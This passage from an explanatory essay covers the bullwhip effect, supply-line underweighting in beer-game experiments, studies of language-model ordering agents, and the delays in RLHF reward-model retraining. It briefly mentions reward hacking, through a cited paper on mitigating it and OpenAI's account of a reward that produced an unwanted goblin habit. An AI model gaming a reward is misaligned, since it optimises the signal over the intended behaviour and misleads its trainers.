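Even the firm-level ratio of about 1.16 looks small compared with the beer game, where the wholesaler, distributor and factory had ratios of 1.6 to 2. But Bray and Mendelson had no records of orders, so they used the cost of goods sold as a stand-in for demand and calculated orders from that and the change in inventory. Quarterly totals also hide any swings that cancel out within three months, including most of the month-end rush. Croson and colleagues, citing Chen and Lee, note that whether a study detects the effect can depend on the length of the periods in its data.

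*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* estimates a much higher average ratio of 1.90 from buyer to supplier. The study linked suppliers to buyers between 1976 and 2009 using American firms' disclosures about their major customers. Comparing linked firms is closer to the usual idea of a supply chain, but a supplier also has other customers, so some of the extra variation it faces may have nothing to do with the buyer in the data.

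### The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023

The recent shortage of computer chips shows how hard it is to find the cause of a particular swing. In September 2021, the U.S. Department of Commerce asked chip makers and their customers for data, and more than 150 companies replied. According to its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, published in January 2022, median demand for the chips that buyers named was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. Buyers' median stock of the scarcest chips had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than 5. Chip factories had been running at over 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020. Carmakers, who can't finish a car without its chips, built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected.

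By 2023 some chip makers had the opposite problem. Micron, a large maker of memory chips, reported revenue of $15.5 billion for its 2023 financial year, about half the $30.8 billion it reported for 2022.

Many commentators attributed the boom and the slump to double ordering, in which frightened buyers ordered the same chips from several suppliers and cancelled once supplies improved. This is plausible, since it had happened in the industry in the 1980s, but the Department of Commerce's results don't include counts of duplicate or cancelled orders. They do show that part of the shortage was physical, because factories were nearly full and fires, winter storms and pandemic closures had interrupted supply. The figure for demand is less reliable because it came from buyers, who had reason to emphasise their needs while the government was looking for ways to help. The department was also using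 the results to argue for $52 billion in support for the industry.

A surge in orders would also have been reasonable without any double ordering. Suppose a buyer's use of chips has risen by 17% since 2019 and its stock has fallen from 40 days' supply to 5. It has to order about 28% more than it did in 2019 to get back to 40 days within a year, or about 62% more to get there within three months. Once the stock is back to normal, orders fall to 17% above the 2019 level. The chip maker sees a boom and then a slump, although the buyer never double ordered and its customers' demand never fell.

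Micron's slump is also a poor guide to what happened to the orders of 2021, because the worst shortages companies reported were in older processors and controllers, analog chips and optical components, not memory. Memory makers suffered from a fall in sales of computers and phones after the pandemic, as well as from customers using up the stock they had built. The figures show a severe shortage and, in one part of the industry, a steep fall in sales afterwards. We can only guess how much of either came from phantom orders, sensible restocking or managers who lost track of what they had ordered.

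### Why field data seldom settle the question

Some of the evidence fits rational ordering better than supply-line neglect. Neglect would not explain why managers order in the last week of the month or when the price drops, or why Hewlett-Packard's resellers cancelled orders as soon as rationing ended. Firms also smooth seasonal demand, which suggests that managers handle delays well when they know what is coming. In the laboratory, Cantor and Katok (2012) found that players in the retailer's role also smoothed their orders when demand had a predictable seasonal pattern.

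When swings continue after the original disturbance has ended, supply-line underweighting explains them better than forecast updating does. Forecast updating amplifies a change in demand, but in the example above the manager's orders return to normal once the busy week drops out of her average. A manager who ignores the supply line can keep a cycle going even when demand is steady. Long cycles in industries with long delays therefore suggest underweighting, but real demand never stays constant long enough to show whether the cycles would have died out.

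Large swings far from the customer are weaker evidence of supply-line underweighting. Sterman shows that oil and gas drilling in America fluctuates about three times as much as production. But drilling adds production capacity, so even careful producers need a burst of drilling for a small, lasting rise in output.

Bray and Mendelson separated the amplification by how early firms could have predicted it, and found that 30% came from changes that were predictable more than nine months ahead. They conclude that the beer game's picture of a manager "frantically amending orders" is incomplete. But the result could fit either explanation, because a manager who ignores the supply line can produce very regular cycles, which a statistician could also forecast months ahead.

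The two kinds of manager can leave identical order records. For example, a retailer might order 100 units, receive 50 and order another 100 the next week. She may have forgotten that the other 50 are still on the way, she may be exaggerating her needs to get a bigger share of limited stock, or she may have good reason to expect a busy month.

Better records wouldn't completely solve this, because researchers would also need to know what demand managers expected. In the beer game, researchers estimate β by checking whether players order less when more is already on the way. But managers in a real firm who expect demand to rise place large orders for several weeks in a row, so their supply line and their new orders are both high. Unless researchers can observe the forecast, these managers will seem to ignore the supply line even if they count every unit in it. The experiments avoided this problem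 by telling players what demand would be. Company accounts, the basis of most large studies, usually contain neither the forecast nor the supply line.

Remedies don't do much to distinguish the explanations either. Inventories fell by up to 25% where suppliers took over their customers' stock control and decided what to send. These suppliers no longer had to guess at demand from their customers' orders, but they could also see everything that was on the way. Bray and Mendelson found that average amplification was a third lower in 1995 to 2008 than in the two decades before. Computers made both forecasting and tracking orders easier in the later period.

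Lee and colleagues proved that the bullwhip effect can arise without human error, and it also appeared in experiments that removed the operational causes. It is less clear whether human error contributes to the effect in real firms. Most firms face the operational causes every day, and these could explain the effect even if managers don't make the beer game players' mistake. Still, there is little reason to assume that managers are immune to that mistake, especially where they override their software or have no single record of everything on order.

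The difference matters for what a firm or government should do. Sterman gives the example of officials limiting how much petrol each driver can buy during a shortage. A limit should shorten the queues if drivers have good reasons to queue, but if they are queuing out of fear, it may convince them that the shortage is serious and bring out more people with nearly full tanks. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, a reporter found one man waiting in a half-mile queue with his tank three-quarters full. When the cause is unclear, shortening the delay is safer, because a long delay worsens the effects of both forecast updating and supply-line underweighting.

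## Attempts to train or equip players

Researchers have tried several remedies in the beer game, including shorter delays, practice, team discussion and better screens. Croson and Donohue (2002), in *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management*, suggested reducing supply-line underweighting by shortening delays and sharing stock and sales figures between the stages. Most of these experiments measured orders or costs and did not estimate β, so when a remedy worked, players may have learned to count the orders on the way, or they may still have ignored them but done less damage.

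### Practice and conversation

Wu and Katok (2005), in *Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect*, showed every player the number of cases in their own supply line, then varied how much the players practised and whether they could talk. The 192 players, mostly business undergraduates, knew that customers would order between 0 and 8 cases a week. Some teams had no practice. In others, each student first played a 20-week game in their later role. In a third group, each student practised running the whole chain alone, placing the orders for all four stages. Everyone then had ten minutes to think about strategy, alone or with their teammates, before the real 48-week game.

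The table gives the median standard deviation of orders. If all four players had followed the order-up-to rule, it would have been about 2.74 at every stage, the same as for customer demand.

| | No discussion | Team discussion |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 3.03 | 2.56 |
| Practice in own role | 3.72 | 2.30 |
| Practice running the whole chain | 2.77 | 1.75 |

Neither kind of practice helped significantly on its own, nor did discussion. Teams that had run the whole chain and then talked did better than teams that had no practice or discussion (p = 0.036). But this was a one-sided test on about 15 teams, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.07.

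The players' comments suggest why practice needed discussion to be effective. Of the 32 students who had practised on the whole chain but couldn't talk, ten said they had planned to keep their orders steady. One wholesaler wanted to "iron out the problem slowly, instead of making one big order". Many gave up such plans when a teammate sent a huge order or shipped nothing. Discussion let teammates agree on a plan and expect each other to keep to it.

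These students had learned to correct gently, which means a lower α. There is less evidence that they learned to count the supply line. Many players in the group with no practice or discussion said they had trouble understanding what outstanding orders were, even though the screen showed the number. Across the experiment, most players blamed the erratic orders they received, and few mentioned their own failure to allow for beer on the way.

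Three of the seven teams with whole-chain practice and discussion came close to a simple plan in which the retailer holds all the spare stock, the other three players run theirs down, and everyone orders 4 cases a week, the average demand. A player who always orders 4 makes no stock corrections, and so cannot order the same correction twice. Cantor and Katok (2012), in *Production smoothing in a serial supply chain*, describe the plan as highly robust, though not the cheapest in a standard beer game. Its weakness is that nobody responds if customers happen to buy more than usual. With demand this variable, the retailer's stock would typically drift about 18 cases up or down over 48 weeks.

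In this group, orders still became more variable at 83% of the steps up the chain, compared with 71% in the group with no practice or discussion. The higher figure need not indicate failure, because the simple plan produces the same pattern even when nobody makes a mistake. To use up their starting stock, the wholesaler, distributor and factory have to order nothing for three, six and nine weeks respectively, so orders vary more at each stage.

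The evidence on practice alone is mixed. Fu and Gonzalez found in two experiments that beer game players improved significantly with repeated practice. Wu and Katok's practice games may have been too short for players to learn much. In Sterman's games, the factory's orders peaked in week 20 and the surplus came afterwards, so a 20-week game could end before players saw the result of ordering too much.

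### The supply line as a number

Wu and Katok had no group without the supply-line display, so they couldn't measure its effect. Haines and Hodges (2024) compared teams with and without such a display in *Decisional Guidance to Promote Motivation in Supply Chain Decision Making*. Students played the wholesaler and distributor, and computers played the retailer and factory. All the students could see the beer moving along the chain and work out how much was coming to them. For some teams, the order form also stated the player's stock and the number of cases on the way. Some teams had a second display listing customer orders, either instead of the first or along with it.

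The table gives the average cost of a team over 52 weeks, in dollars.

| | Supply line not stated | Supply line stated |
|---|---|---|
| Customer demand not listed | 56.05 | 33.55 |
| Customer demand listed | 49.19 | 39.34 |

Showing players the stock and supply line reduced costs by 40% when customer demand was not listed (p = 0.02). The standard deviation of costs fell from 29 to 11, so the display probably prevented some of the most expensive games. Listing customer demand made no significant difference on its own.

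Haines and Hodges present this as the first treatment to confirm that underweighting the supply line causes poor performance. This slightly overstates the result, because the display also stated the player's stock and they didn't estimate β. They also dropped six of the 62 teams because players' descriptions of their strategy showed they had misunderstood the game. Still, all the players already had the information, so the improvement came from making it easier to use.

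Neither experiment showed players the sum of their stock and supply line. A player with 3 cases in stock and 19 on order still had to recognise that the inventory position was 22 and that this was enough. A screen that showed the total beside its target would spare players both steps. It might not be sufficient, since players who heard the best rule in the constant-demand games knew the total to aim for and still had a median β of 0.10.

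### Partners' stock and customers' orders

Information about the rest of the chain has had less consistent effects. Croson and Donohue (2003), in *Impact of POS Data Sharing on Supply Chain Management*, gave players the retailer's sales figures and found that orders became steadier only at the stages far from the customer. Steckel, Gupta and Banerji (2004), in *Supply Chain Decision Making*, found that the benefit depended on the pattern of customer demand. When demand kept changing, as in an S-shaped rise, the sales figures could distract players from their own customers' orders and from their supply line, which may make them underweight the supply line even more. Haines and Hodges cite Tokar and colleagues (2012) for a similar concern, that extra information can overwhelm the people placing orders.

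Showing players one another's stock seems to help mainly when they can see the stock between them and the customer. Croson and Donohue (2005), in *Upstream versus downstream information and its impact on the bullwhip effect*, split 96 MBA students into three groups. One group saw only their own stock, another also saw the stock of everyone between them and the factory, and the third saw the stock of everyone between them and the customer. The average variance of orders was 80.7, 55.1 and 30.1 respectively. A distributor who can see the retailer's stock can work out what customers are buying.

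The statistical evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. Croson and Donohue report p = 0.044 for the fall from 80.7 to 30.1, but their test statistic, z = 1.35, corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.09. The result for distributors and manufacturers alone is stronger (one-sided p = 0.026). Even in the third group, orders became more variable at 83% of the steps up the chain. Croson and Donohue's original stock display had not eliminated the underweighting either.

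### Shorter delays

Steckel and colleagues found that faster ordering and delivery improved performance, whereas shared sales data helped only under some patterns of demand. The stability limit from the shop example shows why speed should help people who ignore the supply line. Cutting the delay from four weeks to two raises the limit on α from 0.445 to 1, so a manager with β = 0 can try to close nearly the whole gap every week and the swings will still fade. This improvement doesn't require her to learn anything, because the shorter delay leaves fewer goods on order for her to overlook.

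Cantor and Katok shortened the supply chain to a retailer and a factory, with delays of two weeks and one week, and the bullwhip effect disappeared. When demand varied randomly between 0 and 8, the orders of 11 of the 14 retailers varied less than customer demand did. The factories neither amplified nor smoothed the orders they received. But each player now had only one partner, so lower coordination risk may explain some of the improvement.

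They also tried charging players for every change in their orders. When customers alternated between ordering 8 cases and none, the charge cut the median standard deviation of retailers' orders from 3.8 to 1.4. When demand was random, the median rose from 2.5 to 3.3, though this could easily be chance. A charge discourages necessary corrections as well as unnecessary ones, and players seem to have benefited only when they could see that a steady order of 4 would be enough.

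Shorter delays help even without human error. *Supply Chain Savings Jump 22% for Companies That Use I.T.* (2000), a news release from INFORMS, a professional society for operations researchers, describes a study by Gérard Cachon and Marshall Fisher. They calculated that cutting delays nearly in half lowered supply-chain costs by 21% on average and halving batch sizes lowered them by 22%, while sharing information saved only 2.2%. They expected shared sales data to be valuable mainly for products with very unpredictable demand, such as toys and fashion.

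### Different people

Moritz and Narayanan studied players in a simulated four-stage chain, focusing on the tendency to underweight the supply line. They found that players' cognitive profile, including how far they reflect before accepting an intuitive answer, contributes to the bullwhip effect. A firm could use this result to choose who places its orders, but it doesn't follow that teaching someone to reflect would raise their β.

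Choosing more experienced players may not help much. Cantor and Katok cite two studies (Holweg and Bicheno; Machuca and Barajas) that found no significant difference between students and managers or executives in games like this one.

### Letting a rule place the orders

A firm can also replace human ordering decisions with software that follows the order-up-to rule. The software has a β of 1 by construction, even if nobody using it understands why β should be 1. In Wu and Katok's game, the best targets were 22 cases for the first three stages and 18 for the factory.

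The rule depends on a correct target. Suppose the shop sells 10 units a week, wants 20 in stock and believes delivery takes four weeks. It sets a target of 60, which covers 40 on the way and 20 on the shelf. If delivery takes six weeks instead, all 60 units are always on the way and the shelf is empty. The stock doesn't oscillate, but it stays at the wrong level until someone changes the target.

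Changing the target can reintroduce supply-line underweighting. Suppose a manager raises the target each week by half of the remaining stock shortage. The software adds each rise to that week's order, so her extra orders are exactly those of the β = 0 manager in the shop example, and her swings will grow in the same way. The software still counts everything on order, but she ignores her earlier changes to the target. She should calculate the target from measured delivery times, or wait longer than the delay before changing it again.

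Errors in the software's records can also keep stock too low. If a supplier drops an order for 8 units without telling the buyer, the software still counts them as on order, and the stock stays 8 short until someone corrects the record. A manager who ignored the supply line would have reordered the units.

Accounting for the supply line is harder when nobody can observe it and it has to be estimated from an assumed delay. Suppose the assumed delay is four weeks, the true delay is six, and the stock is 8 units short. The rule orders 8 extra units in week 1. In week 5 it counts them as delivered, but the stock is still 8 short, so it orders another 8. Underestimating the delay therefore causes double ordering even though the rule is designed to count all outstanding orders. The dosing software for anaemia reduces this risk by fitting its model to each patient's past readings.

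Firms that automate ordering often let managers change the result. *Understanding Supply Chain Replenishment Decisions* describes one such retailer, where researchers collected more than 300,000 decisions by 60 managers. These managers may know things the software doesn't, but their changes can also do harm. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* uses data on perishable goods from an upmarket chain and reports that after a product sold out, staff tended to order less of it than the system proposed. The researchers attribute this to "censorship bias", in which people underestimate demand because recorded sales can't exceed the stock the shop had.

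### Ranking the remedies

The ranking below is a judgment about how good the evidence is that each remedy works, not how much it helps. No pooled estimate exists to settle the order. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) reviewed 53 studies in *The behavioural causes of bullwhip effect in supply chains*, but their aim was to classify the behavioural causes, and they single out automation as a subject that needs more attention. The ranking also includes extra starting stock and announcing the best rule, the two remedies from the constant-demand games.

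| | Remedy | Evidence | Did people count more of the supply line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic order-up-to rule | Follows from arithmetic, given a sound target and records | The rule counts it for them |
| 2 | Shorter delays | Experiments and theory agree | Not shown, but it matters less |
| 3 | Extra starting stock | One experiment, large effect | No clear change |
| 4 | Announcing the best rule | One experiment, steadier orders but no clear saving | Hardly |
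| 5 | Stating a player's own stock and supply line | One experiment, costs 40% lower | Not measured |
| 6 | Showing partners' stock | Several experiments, partly replicated | Perhaps slightly |
| 7 | Whole-chain practice with discussion | One small experiment | Not measured |
| 8 | Sharing sales data | Depends on the stage and on demand | Perhaps, but it can also distract |
| 9 | Practice alone | Conflicting results | Not shown |

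The order of the fifth and sixth is debatable. Showing players their partners' stock ranks lower in part because Katok and colleagues only partly replicated its benefit, but Haines and Hodges's display might do no better in an equally large replication. The display is much easier to adopt, though, because a firm can put its own outstanding orders on a screen without needing anything from its suppliers or customers.

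## Language models as ordering agents

A firm can now place its orders using an agent built on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, instead of a formula. The agent reads the day's figures and any news, then decides what to order. Such agents already do part of the work in many organisations, including AI laboratories. Unlike order-up-to software, an agent has no preset β, so researchers have to estimate it from the agent's orders, as they do with people.

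### Four current models

Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, give the most detailed estimates so far. They tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Each model ran a whole supply chain, with separate agents for the retailer, wholesaler, importer and overseas factory.

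The rules mostly followed Croson and Donohue's game, with days in place of weeks. The agents were told that customers would order between 0 and 8 units a day. Deliveries took four days, or three for the factory. Every day each agent was shown its stock, its backlog and the amount it had ordered but not yet received, and replied with an order and a one-sentence reason. Its goal was to minimise the cost of the whole chain. The instructions did not mention the beer game.

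The researchers then fitted an equation to each model's orders at each stage. It predicts an order from the agent's stock, its supply line, the order it has just received, its previous order and a few other quantities. For example, the Opus importer ordered about 2.5 fewer units for every ten extra units in stock, and about 2.1 fewer for every ten extra units on the way. Dividing the second number by the first gives a β of 0.84.

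By this measure, Terra counted 69% to 90% of the supply line, depending on the stage, Opus 52% to 84%, and Sol 47% to 80%. Sonnet counted 27% as importer and 13% as wholesaler. As retailer and factory, it ordered more when more was already on the way. Sterman's players averaged 34%, but they didn't know what demand to expect. Croson and Donohue's students did, so they are a closer comparison, and their average weights imply only about 13%. Terra, Opus and Sol therefore did much better than people, and Sonnet did about as badly.

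In normal weather, none of the models produced large swings in orders. At every stage, the variance of their orders averaged less than the variance of customer demand, though this comparison can miss some growth in variance from one stage to the next. When Joo and colleagues ran the same chain with Sterman's average estimates in place of the agents, the factory's orders had 3.8 times the variance of customer demand.

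Sonnet's orders stayed steady even though it counted so little of the supply line, probably because it closed only 6% to 8% of a stock gap each day. In the shop example, which also had a four-period delay, a manager who ignored the supply line could avoid overshooting by keeping α below about 10.5%. Sonnet was under that limit, but its chain still cost 77% more than one using the order-up-to rule, mainly because it held more stock.

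### Ordering under a storm warning

The experiment mainly tested what agents do when a typhoon may close the port between the factory and the importer. On day 11, a warning put the chance of a three-day closure at 50%. On day 15, an update raised this to 70% or lowered it to 30%. The closure, if it came, began on day 17. Because deliveries took four days, only orders the importer placed by day 12 could get through the port before a closure.

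A closure would delay about 12 units, so a warning of a 50% chance of closure implies an expected shortage of 6. The researchers' benchmark was an order-up-to rule that added this expected shortage to the importer's target and adjusted it after the update. The table compares the agents with this benchmark.

| | Supply line counted | Extra orders after the warnings (benchmark = 1) | Cost added by the warnings |
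|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 0.9 | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 1.8 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 3.3 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | at most 27% | 2.4 | 169 |

The figures for extra orders cover cases where the update pointed towards a closure. The costs are averaged over closures and false alarms, and those for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. For comparison, the typhoon threat itself added about 28 on average to the costs of an order-up-to chain that received no warning.

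Sol, Opus and Sonnet all ordered too much, and even their retailers and wholesalers stocked up, although the port didn't supply them directly. Like the hoarding in the constant-demand beer games, this is a different mistake from supply-line underweighting.

Sonnet's heavy loss is harder to explain by how much extra stock it ordered, since Opus ordered more and lost much less. With the same amount of extra stock as Sonnet, an order-up-to chain would have lost only 23 to 37. Sonnet bought most of its extra stock too late to arrive before the closure, and it kept ordering while the port was shut. Its wholesaler drained the importer's stock, and the importer's backlog tripled. The other three models ordered less during the closure than they did when they had no warning.

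We would expect an agent that ignores its supply line to repeatedly order goods that can't arrive yet. But the evidence linking cost to how much of the supply line a model counts comes almost entirely from Sonnet. Opus and Sol counted similar shares, yet the warnings raised Opus's costs by more than twice as much as Sol's.

The estimate for Sonnet may also be too low, because an agent that stocks up for a storm can seem to ignore its supply line, as can a real firm that expects higher demand. The equation includes terms for the warning, the closure and the previous order to allow for this, but they may not remove all of the bias. An estimate from periods of normal weather alone would be more convincing.

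The experiment also used only ten sequences of customer demand, one wording of the instructions and the models' low reasoning setting. Sonnet might count more of the supply line at a higher setting. The researchers suggest showing agents their inventory position, which would test whether poor counting causes the losses.

### Earlier models

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results with older models. They used DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, as well as two models designed to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Each combination of models played 32 runs of a 20-round game much like Croson and Donohue's. Orders became more variable up the chain in every combination, and agents consistently gave the supply line less weight than stock (p < 0.001).

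This result is compatible with the newer ones because the two tests measure different things. Jiang and colleagues tested how consistently agents underweighted the supply line, but didn't report by how much. An agent that counts 90% of its supply line fails this test, as does one that counts none of it. Terra, which counted 69% to 90%, would probably have failed it too.

The agents in the earlier study may also have had less information. Their instructions mention demand, inventory, backlog and arriving deliveries, but not a total for everything on order. If the agents weren't shown orders that a supplier had yet to ship, some of their apparent neglect of the supply line came from this missing information. They were also trying to minimise cost, and only those that could see everyone's stock were instructed to consider the whole chain.

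Chains run entirely by reasoning models had lower costs, 35% lower with R1 than with V3 and 12% lower with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.1. But replacing a single agent above the retailer with a reasoning model lowered that agent's costs and raised the chain's total. A firm that upgrades one department's agent could therefore see good results there while raising costs in the rest of the chain.

In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found amplification in all five models they tested: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Gemini was the best at choosing stock for a single selling period but had the worst bullwhip effect in the beer game. Skill at an inventory problem without delays evidently doesn't guarantee skill at one with them. Zhao and colleagues attribute the swings to the models overestimating demand, but they didn't estimate supply-line weights, so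 neglect of the supply line could also be responsible.

Another way to compare models with people is to repeat human experiments with models as the participants. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) did this for nine experiments, including Croson and Donohue's test of whether seeing teammates' stock makes orders steadier. They used 11 models, none of them reasoning models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, three sizes of LLaMA 3 and four sizes of Qwen 2.5. In the main results, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reproduced the effect, but the appendix gives a p-value by which the largest LLaMA would also qualify.

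This is weaker evidence than it appears that the models differ from people. Zhang and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01, and neither Croson and Donohue's original result nor the two later human replications would have met that standard. The models also saw their teammates' inventory positions, while the people saw only stock. A clearer difference is that the models' decisions varied much less than people's do.

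These results don't show how much of the supply line those models accounted for. A model could reproduce the benefit of shared information while ignoring the supply line completely, or fail to reproduce it while accounting for the whole supply line. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may match a human result "for the wrong reason".

### Different orders from the same demand

Order-up-to software always places the same orders for the same demand. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent can order 4 units in one run and 6 in another from the same position.

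In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by running the beer game 30 times with each of three models, keeping customer demand and everything else the same.

| | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation, as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
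| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

On average, GPT-5 mini had 33% lower costs than teams of students playing the same game, and Qwen had 77% lower costs. Older models such as GPT-4o mini had about twice the students' costs. But a firm only gets one run, and an unlucky run could cost twice the average.

The differences between runs grew over time and were larger at stages farther from the customer. Long and colleagues call this the "agent bullwhip". It appeared even when customers ordered exactly 4 units every week, so changes in demand can't have caused it. A small difference in one order changes the stock and backlog that everyone faces later, and the agents respond to those changes.

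Supply-line neglect could worsen the effect of a stray order. An agent that corrects gently and counts what is on order will gradually absorb the error, while an agent with an unstable ordering rule will turn it into a growing swing. Long and colleagues list supply-line neglect among the models' systematic errors, but they don't measure it separately.

Asking the model for 10 or even 100 answers each week and using the most common one didn't make the runs more alike. Voting removes some randomness, but it can't correct a model that usually overreacts, and the remaining randomness builds up along the supply chain.

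Capping each agent's total spending worked better. The cap was based on twice the total customer demand, which ruled out the most extreme orders. For Qwen, average cost fell by 22%, the highest cost fell by 45%, and the relative variation between runs fell from 26% to 12%. The saving is uncertain, since an earlier comparison in the same paper showed a saving of only 3%. A real firm would also have to set the cap without knowing future demand. The cap limits the damage from double ordering but doesn't make an agent account for orders it has already placed.

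Training one shared Qwen model on all four stages of simulated supply chains reduced its average cost further, to 952. Training a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs produced worse results than no training.

The problem persists in newer models. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small models, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, in a 12-period game with different rules. Two runs of Luna had the same demand and the same simulated factory fire, but the variance of the supplier's orders was 8 times that of customer demand in one run and 134 times in the other. Any conclusion drawn from just one of these runs about how Luna responds to a fire would have depended on which run it was.

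All three models amplified demand, largely because they ordered in batches. Luna's retailer, for example, ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, although ordering in bulk saved nothing. The agents' stated reasons suggest that they considered goods in transit. A large amplification ratio does not prove supply-line neglect in either AI agents or real firms.

Amar also found that the game produced false results by recording an order of zero when a model failed to return an answer. These zeros looked like erratic decisions. The failures accounted for 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions in the first round, and Amar now records them separately.

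### Bias or imitation

Even a clear finding that a model neglects its supply line wouldn't show that it does so for the same reason as people. The beer game is famous, and language models have almost certainly been trained on descriptions of it. A model that recognises the game might order as players typically do. It might instead apply the game's well-known lesson and count the supply line carefully, so recognition could also explain a good result. Leaving out the game's name, as Joo and colleagues did, helps only a little when the four companies, the 12 units of starting stock and the costs all come from well-known versions of the game.

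Jiang and colleagues also tested agents that had learned to order purely by trial and error in a simulation. These agents underweighted the supply line too, which suggests that the bias can arise without imitation. A simple formula that subtracts incoming shipments did not show the bias, so the test doesn't find it in every ordering method. But because the trial-and-error agents knew nothing about people, the same statistical pattern in a language model isn't enough to show that the model shares a human habit of thought.

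Better evidence would come from an unfamiliar task with the same structure as the beer game, such as adjusting a drug dose or filling a reservoir, with new numbers and a different delay. A single agent should control the whole system, so that there is no doubt about partners, and should know what demand to expect. If the agent still underweighted the supply line, recall of the beer game would be an unlikely explanation.

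The next step would be to test whether the agent responds to help as people do. In the constant-demand games, explaining the best rule hardly changed how much of the supply line people counted. If the same explanation brought a model's β close to 1, the model had probably failed to work out the rule, which is a different problem from the human one. Displays may also affect models and people differently. Stating the stock and supply line helped people in Haines and Hodges's experiment, but Long and colleagues found that giving agents their inventory position or supply line helped little and often made the swings worse.

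A firm can check an agent's weights without knowing their cause. Joo and colleagues recommend that before a firm lets an agent restock on its own, it test whether the agent orders less when its supply line rises. A firm could also have a formula propose each order and the agent check it for mistakes. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a case in which a formula recommended ordering nothing because 936 units seemed to be on the way. An agent based on Google's Gemini worked out that some of those orders had been lost, put the true figure at 390 and ordered 210 more. The researchers chose this case to illustrate what such agents can do. They also describe one in which Gemini kept finding nonexistent patterns in demand.

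## How the findings apply to teams that retrain reward models

A team that retrains a reward model is more like a doctor treating anaemia than a player in the beer game. The team makes a change, such as revising the instructions for the people who judge an AI system's outputs, and sees the effect on the policy only after more training and testing. Like the doctor, it can't be sure beforehand how strong the effect will be.

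The comparison covers only part of AI training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) points out that for mathematics and programming, developers now normally use rewards that a program can check, for instance by running tests on the code. Reward models trained on human preferences remain useful for tasks such as counselling and fiction, where nobody can write such a check.

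### One round of retraining

Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. When a team uses it to correct a fault, a round goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone notices the fault, because users complain or a routine measurement rises.
2. The team changes the guidelines for its annotators, the people who judge outputs, or asks them for a particular kind of label.
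3. The annotators read pairs of outputs and choose the better one in each pair.
4. The team retrains the reward model so that the chosen outputs score higher than the rejected ones.
5. It trains the policy to score well on the new reward model.
6. It tests the new policy, first on stored prompts and then perhaps on a small share of users, and releases it if the results are good.

A correction can be under way but not yet visible at any point between the second step and the sixth. A new guideline has no effect until annotators have applied it to enough outputs. Their labels then go unused until the team trains the next reward model, and that model goes unused until the next policy training. The trained policy must then be tested. Meanwhile, users are still talking to the old version, and the measured fault does not change.

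Teams can't avoid the wait by stockpiling labels, because older labels are a poor guide to newer outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists two main difficulties with preference data: it is complicated and costly to collect, and it needs to come from outputs of the model in training. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report that one of Meta's reward models, trained on labels up to September 2024, matched annotators' choices on 72.5% of comparisons in the September batch but only 57.2% in the October batch, where guessing would give 50%.

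At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week, as they describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Each time, they added the new labels to the old ones and trained a new policy. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of a family of chat models, describes weekly batches of labels, more than a million comparisons in total, and five successive versions of the policy.

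More recent cycles range from hours to months. Nie and colleagues made 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Four batches of labels from late 2024 are dated 25, 31 and 41 days apart. The team released eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month, and tested each for seven days on randomly chosen users. A new guideline that just missed one batch of labels could therefore take about two months to show in users' behaviour, although the paper doesn't report how long individual corrections took.

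Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a fast release cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They release a new version of Composer, a coding model, as often as every five hours. Their reward comes from users' reactions, which usually arrive within an hour, so they don't have to wait for annotators.

A correction can also come too late for a model that is already in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company first clearly saw the pattern in November, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when mentions of goblins in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. Months later, after another rise, it traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. It retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had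 started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the same habit when it was released. The company added an instruction to the model's prompt to suppress it.

Two of these corrections had very different delays. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell once the personality was gone, while the change to the reward could help only models not yet trained. The team knew that the earlier fix had missed GPT-5.5, so the prompt instruction wasn't an overcorrection. It could become one if it stayed in place for a later model trained without the faulty reward.

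### What corresponds to stock and supply line

The terms from the ordering rule each have a counterpart in retraining.

| In a supply chain | In reward-model retraining |
|---|---|
| Stock | The policy's measured behaviour, such as the share of answers that contain a fault |
| Supply line | Pending corrections, which the team has made but can't yet see in that measurement |
| Acquisition delay | The time from making a correction to seeing its effect |
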